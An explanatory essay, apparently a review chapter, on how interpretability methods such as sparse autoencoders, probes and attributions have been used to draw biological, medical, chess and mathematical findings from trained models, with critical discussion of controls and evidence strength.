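A reviewer called the barrier argument circular because Abf1 and Reb1 are already known to hold nucleosomes in place. A model of nucleosomes must learn this, so finding a "barrier" at one of their motifs would not be a discovery. The researchers responded by showing that most barriers were not near a known binding site of these proteins. Many consisted of several runs of A, which no known yeast transcription factor binds. This answers the objection for those barriers, but it is unknown how runs of A could form a barrier.

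### Three edits to a yeast gene

To test the corrected model in the laboratory, McAnany and colleagues tried to move a nucleosome. In yeast with plenty of phosphate, a nucleosome covers a strong binding site for the protein Pho4, next to the gene PHO5. The researchers used a program to search for up to three mutations that would uncover the site without changing it. In the design they chose, two of the mutations created a new Abf1 motif about 20 bases away, which the model predicted would push the nucleosome to the right.

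They made the three mutations in yeast with CRISPR and mapped the nucleosomes again. The nucleosome had moved to the right, exposing the Pho4 site, while most other nucleosomes stayed where they were.

The first version of the paper reported only this success. A reviewer asked how many designs the researchers had tried, since one success doesn't indicate the success rate. The final version includes two more designs, only one of which behaved as predicted. The researchers couldn't make a fourth edit in the cells. Two successes out of three, all at the same gene, show that the model can make useful predictions about new sequences, but they don't give a reliable success rate.

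Another reviewer said that the edits tested the model and the search program more than they tested PISA, because an ordinary attribution might have explained the designs just as well. McAnany and colleagues agreed and rewrote the passage. PISA had contributed earlier by making the enzyme correction possible.

Another suggestion was to check PISA against embryos that lack a transcription factor. Some stretches of fruit fly DNA stay accessible without the protein Zelda, and PISA ought to assign Zelda's motif little influence there. The researchers compared the model's Zelda motifs with data from embryos with reduced Zelda, but left the comparison out of the paper because, they said, it showed how accurate the model was and did not test PISA. All the reviewers accepted the revised version.

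## Searching protein and genome models for biology

BPNet learned from laboratory measurements of four named proteins, so the biologists who studied it knew roughly what it could have learned. Protein and genome language models learn from sequences alone. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues. Protein models train by predicting hidden residues in natural proteins from the remaining ones. Genome models train similarly on DNA, often by predicting the next base.

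These models are trained without labels for what any protein does, but evolution has left clues in the sequences. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may survive only when the other changes to fit, so each residue helps predict the other. Residues that hold a metal atom in place hardly vary between species. A model that predicts residues well has to pick up patterns like these. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* notes that in ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, success at predicting residues correlates with success at predicting the protein's shape.

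*From conservation scores to language models* reviews studies of attention maps from protein language models, where the links are between residues instead of words. Up to 63% of the strongest links in some parts of a model joined residues that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that this correlation doesn't prove that the model's predictions depend on the protein's shape.

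Biologists want to search the models because finding patterns by hand is slow. As of 2025, the main database of short protein motifs contained only about 350, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual units in a protein model are hard to interpret because each takes part in several unrelated patterns, a property called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these patterns. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied one to a small version of ESM-2 that has six layers and produces 320 activations per residue in each layer. Their autoencoder converts those 320 numbers into 10,240, most of which are zero for any given residue.

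It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder, and a loss that training tries to make as small as possible:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)
- Decoder: x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here x is the list of activations for one residue, and z gives the strength of each of the n learned features. W is a table of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches many features off. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector d by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. The first term of the loss is the squared error of this reconstruction. The second term penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Designers usually fix the length of each d, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the vectors long and the strengths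 tiny.

Suppose there are two activations and three features, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The activations (1.2, 1.6) can be rebuilt exactly as 1.2 of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second, or as 2 of the third. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for the first way and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single feature. With more features than activations, the autoencoder can give separate features to patterns that share the same units of the network.

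A common variant, called TopK, drops the sparsity penalty, keeps the k strongest features, and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses it on a model trained on neural recordings.

Training a sparse autoencoder keeps features that help reconstruct the model's activations with few features active at a time, whether or not they correspond to anything a biologist would recognise.

### Matching features to annotations

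To find out what a feature responds to, researchers compare the residues where it is active with a database in which biologists have marked the known parts of proteins. Suppose a feature is active on 60 residues, the database marks 80 as part of a binding site, and 48 residues are in both groups.

- Precision is the share of the feature's residues that have the annotation: 48 / 60 = 0.8.
- Recall is the share of annotated residues on which the feature is active: 48 / 80 = 0.6.
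- F1 combines the two: 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.69.

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high, but ordinary recall is low for very specific features. Simon and Zou found a feature that is active on two positions in a type of enzyme region hundreds of residues long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011. They counted recall by region instead, giving a feature full credit for a region if it was active anywhere inside it. This feature's recall rose to 1. If the 80 residues in the example belonged to four binding sites and the feature was active in all four, its F1 would rise from 0.69 to 0.89. This measure suits features that mark one key position, but it also makes it easier for a feature to count as a match.

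Chance matches are a bigger problem. Comparing 10,000 features with 400 annotations takes 4 million tests. If each test had a 1% chance of a false match, a researcher would expect 40,000 false matches, an average of four per feature. Almost any feature could then be given a convincing but false biological label.

Testing the matches again on new proteins removes most of those that arose by chance. If chance matches in the two tests are independent, about 400 of the 40,000 would remain. A stricter threshold for counting a match also helps. Simon and Zou compared their features with 433 annotations from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed proteins, using five cut-offs for when a feature counts as active, for a total of about 22 million comparisons per layer. They counted a match only if F1 was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. Even with perfect recall, that requires a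 precision above one third, whereas a feature that was active at random would have a precision of about 1% for an annotation that covers 1% of residues.

Testing a feature on new proteins can't show whether a real match is trivial. For instance, a feature that detects only the amino acid cysteine would overlap with the annotation for disulfide bonds in any set of proteins, because these bonds link pairs of cysteines. To find out how many such matches to expect, researchers need to run a control on a network that has learned nothing.

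### What the protein features matched

In the layer with the most matches, Simon and Zou found 2,548 features that matched an annotation. A single layer's features covered up to 143 annotations, including zinc fingers, enzyme active sites and the tags that direct proteins to mitochondria. When they scored the network's own units the same way, at most 46 per layer matched, covering 15 annotations.

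As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight tables and trained new autoencoders on the result. None of the new features matched a biological annotation, although hundreds matched individual amino acids. Simon and Zou tried 20 settings per layer for the real network and only six for the shuffled one, but that is very unlikely to explain why the real network had thousands of matching features and the shuffled one had none. The control is good evidence that the annotated features depend on what ESM-2 learned.

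These matches were all known biology, since the annotations came from an existing database. The new results came from apparent mistakes. One feature, which marks a position in a motif called the Nudix box, was highly active on a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot, although every other highly activated protein did. Simon and Zou found the motif listed for that protein in a second database, InterPro, so Swiss-Prot was missing a label for a motif that was already known. They also proposed binding sites in a family of bacterial enzymes where no database marks them, and say these need further work to validate.

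The researchers also tested a few features by intervening on them. In collagen, every third residue is glycine. When they increased three features associated with this repeating pattern at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict glycine at a hidden position three residues later. Increasing features that detect glycine but not the pattern affected only the position they changed. This is direct evidence of what the features do inside ESM-2, though only for one simple pattern.

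Fewer than 20% of the features matched any annotation. To describe the others, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet information on proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to write a description. Claude then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72.

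### Meaningful features in untrained networks

A description can predict a feature's activity well even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature from examples, then used that description to judge which words in other texts activated the feature. In many cases, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

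Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so the autoencoder can assign a feature to that word, and the explanation "active on the word *whale*" is then accurate. When Heap and colleagues replaced each occurrence of a word with new random numbers, the explanations' scores fell to about chance.

The trained and random networks differed in a way the scores didn't reflect. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks mostly kept responding to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything learned, and recommend running a random network as a routine control.

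Simon and Zou can answer this objection for their annotated features, because the biological matches disappeared when they ran that control. The hundreds of amino acid features in their shuffled network are the protein equivalent of features for single words. This answer doesn't extend to Claude's descriptions, whose correlation of 0.72 would be more informative alongside the same figure for the shuffled network.

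Network size may also matter. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random networks among their smallest models, and the version of ESM-2 in InterPLM has only 8 million weights, so researchers who study larger protein models should repeat the control rather than rely on the InterPLM result.

### Hypotheses from other protein studies

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied the protein language model ESM-2 and built a tool called InterProt for viewing its features. They found features for concepts ranging from local folds, such as helices, to entire protein domains. Some features were useful for making predictions but matched no known function. Adams and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to investigate, that these may play a part in mechanisms biologists haven't discovered.

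Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, matched features with protein families and molecular functions. Bonnie Berger, the senior author, told IBM Think that the features were easier to interpret than the network's own units in every layer the team tested. Onkar Gujral, the lead author, said such features might help drug developers discard unpromising candidates. The study compared features with existing categories, so it supports the claim that the model contains known biology. Researchers would need a separate trial to find out whether the features lead to better choices of drug candidates.

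A feature is easier to test in the laboratory when it points to particular residues. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features corresponded to known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds, while others pointed to residues that nobody had linked to stability. These residues are only candidates until someone changes them and measures the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds. The study also found that interpreting the features still depends heavily on experts examining each one by hand.

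### A virus feature in a genome model

Evo 2 is a genome language model trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on it and reported several biological features, including one (feature 19746) associated with prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Biologists have long known about prophages, but the result was interesting because Evo 2 appeared to have learned to recognise them without labels.

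*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, independently tested the feature on every genome in its test set. In some genomes, the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others, it was noisy throughout or active in regions unrelated to prophages.

The researchers grouped the feature's activity into predicted regions and scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. The feature averaged 0.636, while a neural network classifier based on Evo 2 averaged 0.680. That is a respectable score for a feature that the autoencoder found without labels. But the feature works in some genomes and fails in others, so "prophage feature" is too neat a name. A biologist who saw only a few well-chosen genomes could easily miss the failures.

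### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious claim for this kind of work came in January 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente said they had discovered a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model's internals. The details are in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

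Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Part of the data was cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from these fragments, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and the rest were similar to them in age and sex.

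The researchers first trained probes on the activations that the classifier receives, and the probes accurately predicted both methylation and fragment length. To find out which of these mattered for the diagnosis, the researchers trained a TopK sparse autoencoder and used gradients to attribute the classifier's output to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier work on cell-free DNA in Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation.

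This is fairly good evidence about the model, but the researchers don't report intervening by changing the fragments' lengths or switching off the nine features to see whether the diagnoses changed. They also don't describe a control on an untrained Pleiades, which might encode length too, simply because a longer fragment gives it more bases to process.

To test the biological claim without Pleiades, the researchers built a logistic regression from fragment lengths. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate variables for 81 people. They repeated variable selection on 100 random resamples of those people and kept the 11 variables chosen at least 90% of the time. Resampling removes variables that depend on one or two people, but it can't remove an effect shared by the whole group, such as one caused by how a laboratory handled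 the blood samples.

The better safeguard was a second group, 25 people from the OPTIMA study, who differed from the Oxford group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The researchers also built comparison models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Information in the model | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
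| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals are too wide to say how much better, or to be confident that it beats methylation. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, the AUC would be based on 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and a single patient's score dropping from the highest to the lowest would lower it by about 0.08.

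The final classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease and their controls, which the researchers take as a sign that it detects Alzheimer's and not brain disease in general. But a classifier that transferred poorly to new datasets would also score about 0.5, and the only evidence against that explanation comes from the 25 people in OPTIMA.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect the disease or an artefact of how the data were collected. An artefact is a realistic possibility. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of research on fragment patterns, describes a study in which healthy people had more short fragments in their blood half an hour after a meal, and fewer after two hours. Collection tubes and centrifuge settings can also distort the pattern. Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by ranking the 354 regions within each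 person instead of comparing raw lengths. Ranking removes effects that shift all regions equally, but not those that affect some regions more than others.

"Novel" also needs qualifying, because a 2025 review, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, had already described differences in fragment patterns between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people as potentially useful for diagnosis. In an exploratory study described in the fragment review, patients had less DNA at two typical fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 bases. But *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median lengths of 167 and 165 bases respectively, a difference easily explained by chance.

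Neither result settles whether Goodfire is right, because both concern fragment lengths over the whole sample, while the ranking is designed to remove overall differences and keep only differences between regions. The use of lengths in particular regions, which Pleiades led the researchers to try, seems to be new.

No one appears to have independently confirmed the biomarker yet. In January, the companies said that validation in larger groups was under way. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is running SANDBOX, a clinical study of Pleiades, at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. A good result would support Pleiades as a diagnostic tool, but it would confirm the biomarker only if the researchers also tested the simple model based on fragment length.

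The research article calls the work an "early proof-of-concept", but Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page advertises it as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like Pleiades). The article's cautious description is the accurate one, because the only separate test of Alzheimer's patients included 25 people.

### Whether a search would have found as much

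Training an autoencoder and labelling its features takes substantial resources, and a simpler method may work as well. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, stored 26 million activations from a language model, each with the text that produced it. They gave an AI agent an activation to explain, without showing it the original text. The agent looked up the most similar stored activations, read their texts and guessed a common theme, such as music. It averaged some of those activations into a concept vector, subtracted that vector from the activation it was explaining, and searched again for the next theme.

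On summaries of bills from the US Congress and short Wikipedia passages, the agent identified more of the main concepts than a sparse autoencoder did. It also beat activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. At first it did poorly on the bills because the stored texts included few legal documents. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this, whereas an autoencoder would have needed retraining. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained interpretability tools don't yet provide significant insights beyond what a search of their training data can recover.

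The comparison may have put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because the researchers averaged the activations over each passage, while autoencoders learn from the activations of single words. The agent also relied on the language model's activations to decide which texts were similar, so the result doesn't mean researchers can ignore the model and just read the data.

The result may not apply to biology, since Balasubramanian and Feizi tested only a text model. Their agent could read the retrieved passages and identify what they had in common. Retrieved protein sequences are much harder to interpret unless some are already annotated, and the features that interest biologists most are those without annotations. An autoencoder gives biologists a list of patterns to investigate before they know what to search for.

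Where annotations exist, biologists should compare the autoencoder with a search. For the missing Nudix label, they could look for labelled proteins with similar activations, or simply similar sequences, and check whether these point to the same motif. InterPro already listed this motif, so biologists could have found it without the autoencoder. Cancer researchers were also already using fragment length to detect tumours from blood, so they did not need Pleiades to find that signal. Goodfire argues that interpretability helps researchers choose which of many possible signals to test first. Measuring that benefit would require giving one team the model's features and another only the published literature, then counting how many of each team's first few choices are confirmed in new patients.

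## What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without seeing any human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it improved by playing against itself until it was stronger than any human player. The protein models also trained without labels, but it is easier to test what a network has learned about chess, because players have named and debated the game's concepts for centuries and programmers have turned many of them into exact formulas.

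AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a value, which predicts the result of the game, and a probability for each possible next move. A search program uses both to look ahead before it chooses a move. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are random too. The search finds slightly better moves than the network suggests, so the network is trained to imitate the search's choices. It is also trained to predict who won. The improved network then plays the next games.

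### From chess concepts to probes

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. A journal published a version of the study in 2022.

The researchers defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For "has a pair of bishops", the number is 1 if the player has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. Other concepts have a range of values, such as mobility, which depends on how many squares a player's pieces attack. The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that judges positions with handwritten formulas. They programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

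They then computed each concept for positions from 100,000 recorded human games, fed the same positions to AlphaZero, and trained linear probes to predict the concept from the activations. The network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. If z is the list of activations in one layer, the probe's prediction is w · z + b, where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

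(1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error over N positions, where cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n. The second part penalises weights, so the probe relies on only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts its result into a probability.

A probe has to be simple for its success to be informative. A large network trained on AlphaZero's activations could learn the concept itself, so its accuracy would be weak evidence that AlphaZero had learned it.

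The researchers scored the probes on about 30,000 positions that were not used in training. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the probe gives 1, r² is 0.75.

Researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and saved version of the network across a million training steps. Plotting each concept's probe scores by layer and training step shows when AlphaZero acquired information about the concept and where in the network that information is easiest to read.

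### What the probes found

Stockfish's overall score for a position combines all its other evaluations. At the start of training, the probes could hardly predict this score from AlphaZero's activations. Accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps, r² was above 0.75 in the tenth layer and beyond. Many other concepts began to become easier to predict at around 32,000 steps. A second training run, with different random starting weights, gave very similar results.

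One of the custom concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Probes predicted this more accurately in deeper layers, which suggests that the network itself accounts for the opponent's replies instead of leaving all lookahead to the search. For some other concepts, such as Stockfish's assessment of threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may use that information for later calculations and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A researcher who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never represented threats.

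McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. This is probably because the programs handle exchanges differently. Stockfish searches to the end of an exchange before scoring the position, so its scoring formula doesn't have to allow for a queen that is about to be taken. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for such captures. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step the researchers tried, so they hadn't picked it for being striking.

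### Three controls for a probe

With 16,384 activations to choose from, a probe might score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Researchers use three controls to check:

- Random targets: train the probe to predict random numbers assigned to the positions. If it scores well on new positions, the test is faulty.
- Raw inputs: train the probe on the board itself. If it does as well there as on the activations, the network's calculations haven't made the concept any easier to read.
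- An untrained network: train the probe on activations from random weights. Even a random network combines its inputs in thousands of ways, and some combinations may happen to be useful.

McGrath and colleagues ran the controls for random targets and raw inputs. The raw-input control showed that some probes succeed trivially. For example, a probe can read the number of pieces on each side from the board or from any layer at any stage of training, so its accuracy isn't evidence of learning. They didn't run a separate control on an untrained network, but the saved versions from early in training serve much the same purpose. Probes for the overall Stockfish score did badly until the network had trained for thousands of steps, so random weights alone can't explain their later accuracy.

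As with race in a diagnostic network, none of these controls shows that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves. A probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the concept in most games. McGrath and colleagues discuss testing for this by intervening on the activations, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from attack. Removing the queen from the board to change "can capture the queen" also puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids that problem but may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

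### Material first, king safety later

To connect the concepts with AlphaZero's judgement of a position, the researchers reversed the direction of prediction. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's value output from the concepts:

value ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A large weight w means the concept is strongly associated with a better or worse assessment. The researchers repeated the fit for successive versions of the network.

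Material, the total worth of the pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, mobility and threats began to matter from about 32,000. When the formula used only the number of each kind of piece, its weights had settled by 128,000 steps close to the values commonly given in beginners' books: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The formula is a surrogate, like the regression ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores, so the network may not calculate its assessment from these concepts.

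The researchers had versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training play each other, and gave Kramnik 100 randomly chosen games from each of three pairings to assess. He wrote his assessments before seeing the probing results.

Vladimir Kramnik thought the version from 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely and lost by entering bad exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps evaluated material well. The main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks on its own king and overestimated its own attacks. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero predicted much better which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes took sacrificed pieces, defended against the attack, and won with the extra material.

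The expert's assessments match the order in the fitted formula. They are a different kind of evidence, and he made them without knowing what the formula showed. They would be even stronger evidence if he also didn't know which version was older, because a player who knows that will probably expect AlphaZero to learn about material before subtler ideas. The study doesn't report whether he knew.

Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win through short forcing sequences, before positional play, which depends on long-term plans. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all considered equal for both sides. Each pair of versions then played 1,000 games from each set of openings.

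| Newer version against older | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Estimated rating gap (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

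The newer version gained slightly more in tactical openings both times, which McGrath and colleagues call circumstantial evidence. It is weak even as circumstantial evidence, since the newer version in the first pairing scored 89.1% in tactical openings and 87.7% in positional ones, counting a draw as half a point. Quiet openings also tend to produce more draws, which could narrow the rating gap regardless of the order in which AlphaZero learned its skills.

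Some of AlphaZero's preferences depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply with a pawn move or with a knight move called the Berlin defence, which Kramnik made fashionable among top players. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero ended up giving the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while in the other two it gave the pawn move over 85%. The two replies are about equally good, so a player who studied only one run could mistake a chance preference for evidence of the Berlin's strength or weakness.

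### Looking for concepts without names

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has defined. McGrath and colleagues therefore also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using labels. They recognised some, such as the squares a bishop or queen could reach along a diagonal, but most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The unexplained patterns could have been new chess ideas or meaningless products of the method.

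Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find the new ideas. Instead of labels, they used the choices AlphaZero makes. From a given position, its search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If an idea lies behind the preference, some direction in the activations should be stronger along the preferred line than along a rejected one. They looked for the simplest such direction v:

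minimise Σ|vᵢ| subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

zₜ⁺ holds the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ holds them after t moves of the rejected line. The sum favours vectors that use few activations. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1.

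Suppose there are only two activations, and the preferred line exceeds the rejected one by (2, 1) after one move and by (4, −1) after two. With a required margin of 1, the vector (1/3, 1/3) works because it gives exactly 1 both times, and its weights add to 0.67. The vector (0.5, 0) also works, giving 1 and 2, but its weights add to only 0.5, so the method chooses it and ignores the second activation.

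The real network has thousands of activations, so some vector will separate almost any small set of lines. A vector that does this is therefore only a candidate and may be meaningless. Schut and colleagues used two filters to discard most of the candidates.

One filter tests whether a concept can be taught. The researchers collected positions, called prototypes, that scored highly on the candidate vector. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to imitate the full network's move probabilities on some of these prototypes. If this student then chose the full network's moves more often on prototypes it had not seen, the positions must have something in common that another network can learn, so a vector that picked out unrelated positions would fail the test.

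The other filter tests for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and human games through the network, and for each set they computed a ranked list of directions u₁, u₂, … that account for most of the variation in the activations. They then measured how well the first k directions could rebuild the concept vector:

errorₖ = min ‖v − (β₁u₁ + … + βₖuₖ)‖²

The minimum is over all multipliers β. The concept counts as novel if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better than those from human games.

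The filter measures what appears in human games, which isn't the same as what humans know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure. The filter also relies solely on AlphaZero's activations to represent human games. It is a sensible way to shorten the list, but confirming that an idea is absent from human play requires testing humans.

### The trial with four grandmasters

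The researchers recruited four of the world's best players: Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion in 2024. Each worked through puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases:

- In phase 1, the player chose a move in each position and explained the choice.
- In phase 2, the player saw the same positions again, this time with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations.
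- In phase 3, the player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without help.

Nobody could put the concepts into words, so the grandmasters had to work out from the examples what the positions had in common.

All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often in phase 3 than in phase 1, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. They described many of the ideas as clever or interesting, but also as complicated and unnatural for a human. These comments support the claim of novelty better than the comparison of games does, since grandmasters would recognise a standard idea at once.

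Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles per phase. The smallest gain, 6 points, is one more correct answer out of 16, which is not evidence of improvement by itself. A gain of 42 points is five more correct answers out of 12.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. Suppose the players learned nothing and had a one-in-three chance of solving any puzzle in either phase. With 12 puzzles per phase, each player would have about a 41% chance of doing better the second time, and there would be about a 3% chance that all four did.

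The trial also had no comparison group, which is a harder problem. Because the puzzles in phase 3 were new, the players can't have simply remembered the answers, but practice may still have helped. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster knows that the expected answer is often a move that looks wrong, and can guess accordingly without grasping any particular concept. The later puzzles may also have been easier.

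A control group could help distinguish between these explanations. It would do the same puzzles in phases 1 and 3, but in phase 2 it would study AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts. If it improved as much as the original group, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style or the format of the test. Only a larger gain in the group that saw the concept examples would show that the concept vectors had captured something specific that could be taught.

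Another limitation is that the trial counted a move as correct if AlphaZero preferred it, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero. Agreement is a good guide to strong play because AlphaZero beats every human, but AlphaZero can still be wrong about a single position. The researchers didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards, which would be hard to measure with four people whose results depend on many other factors.

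The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes the concepts as "machine-unique knowledge" and still relies on four grandmasters. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial independently or added a comparison group. Grandmasters are scarce, but a first attempt could use strong club players, who could take part in much larger numbers. They might fail to learn ideas that a grandmaster can, but a clear difference between a taught group and a comparison group would be better evidence of teaching than improvement in four grandmasters with no comparison group.

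## How an attribution led to a theorem about knots

Mathematicians who get an idea from a network can try to prove it, whereas chess players can't prove that an idea from AlphaZero is sound. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković et al., 2021) describes how researchers at DeepMind worked with mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney on two problems. For one of them, an attribution led to a theorem about knots.

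### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting the string. A knot invariant is a quantity that doesn't change when the string bends or stretches, so two drawings with different values of an invariant must show different knots.

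Geometric invariants are measurements of the space around the knot. For most knots, called hyperbolic knots, this space has exactly one natural curved geometry, so its volume and lengths are properties of the knot. Other invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, an even whole number that mathematicians can calculate from any surface that has the knot as its edge.

The two kinds of invariant come from very different branches of mathematics, and a link between them would let mathematicians use results from one branch in the other. They had reasons to expect one. The volume conjecture, for example, proposes that a knot's volume is encoded in a series of algebraic invariants. But Alex Davies said in Live Science's *DeepMind cracks 'knot' conjecture that bedeviled mathematicians for decades* that there was "no proven connection" between the two kinds before this work.

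### From a dozen measurements to three

The team hypothesized that a knot's geometry predicts its signature. They chose the signature because it is easy to calculate even for large knots, and because it is a whole number, which a network can predict by choosing from a short list. They generated random knots, calculated about a dozen geometric invariants for each, and trained a neural network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from those invariants.

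The network's results on knots it had not seen were good evidence of a pattern. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, and was never off by more than 2, which is one step on a scale of even numbers.

To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers calculated a gradient attribution for each one:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is an input, such as the volume, and L is the training loss. The formula takes the absolute value of the gradient of L with respect to xᵢ and averages it over N knots. The researchers retrained the network ten times with different random starts and data splits to get error bars.

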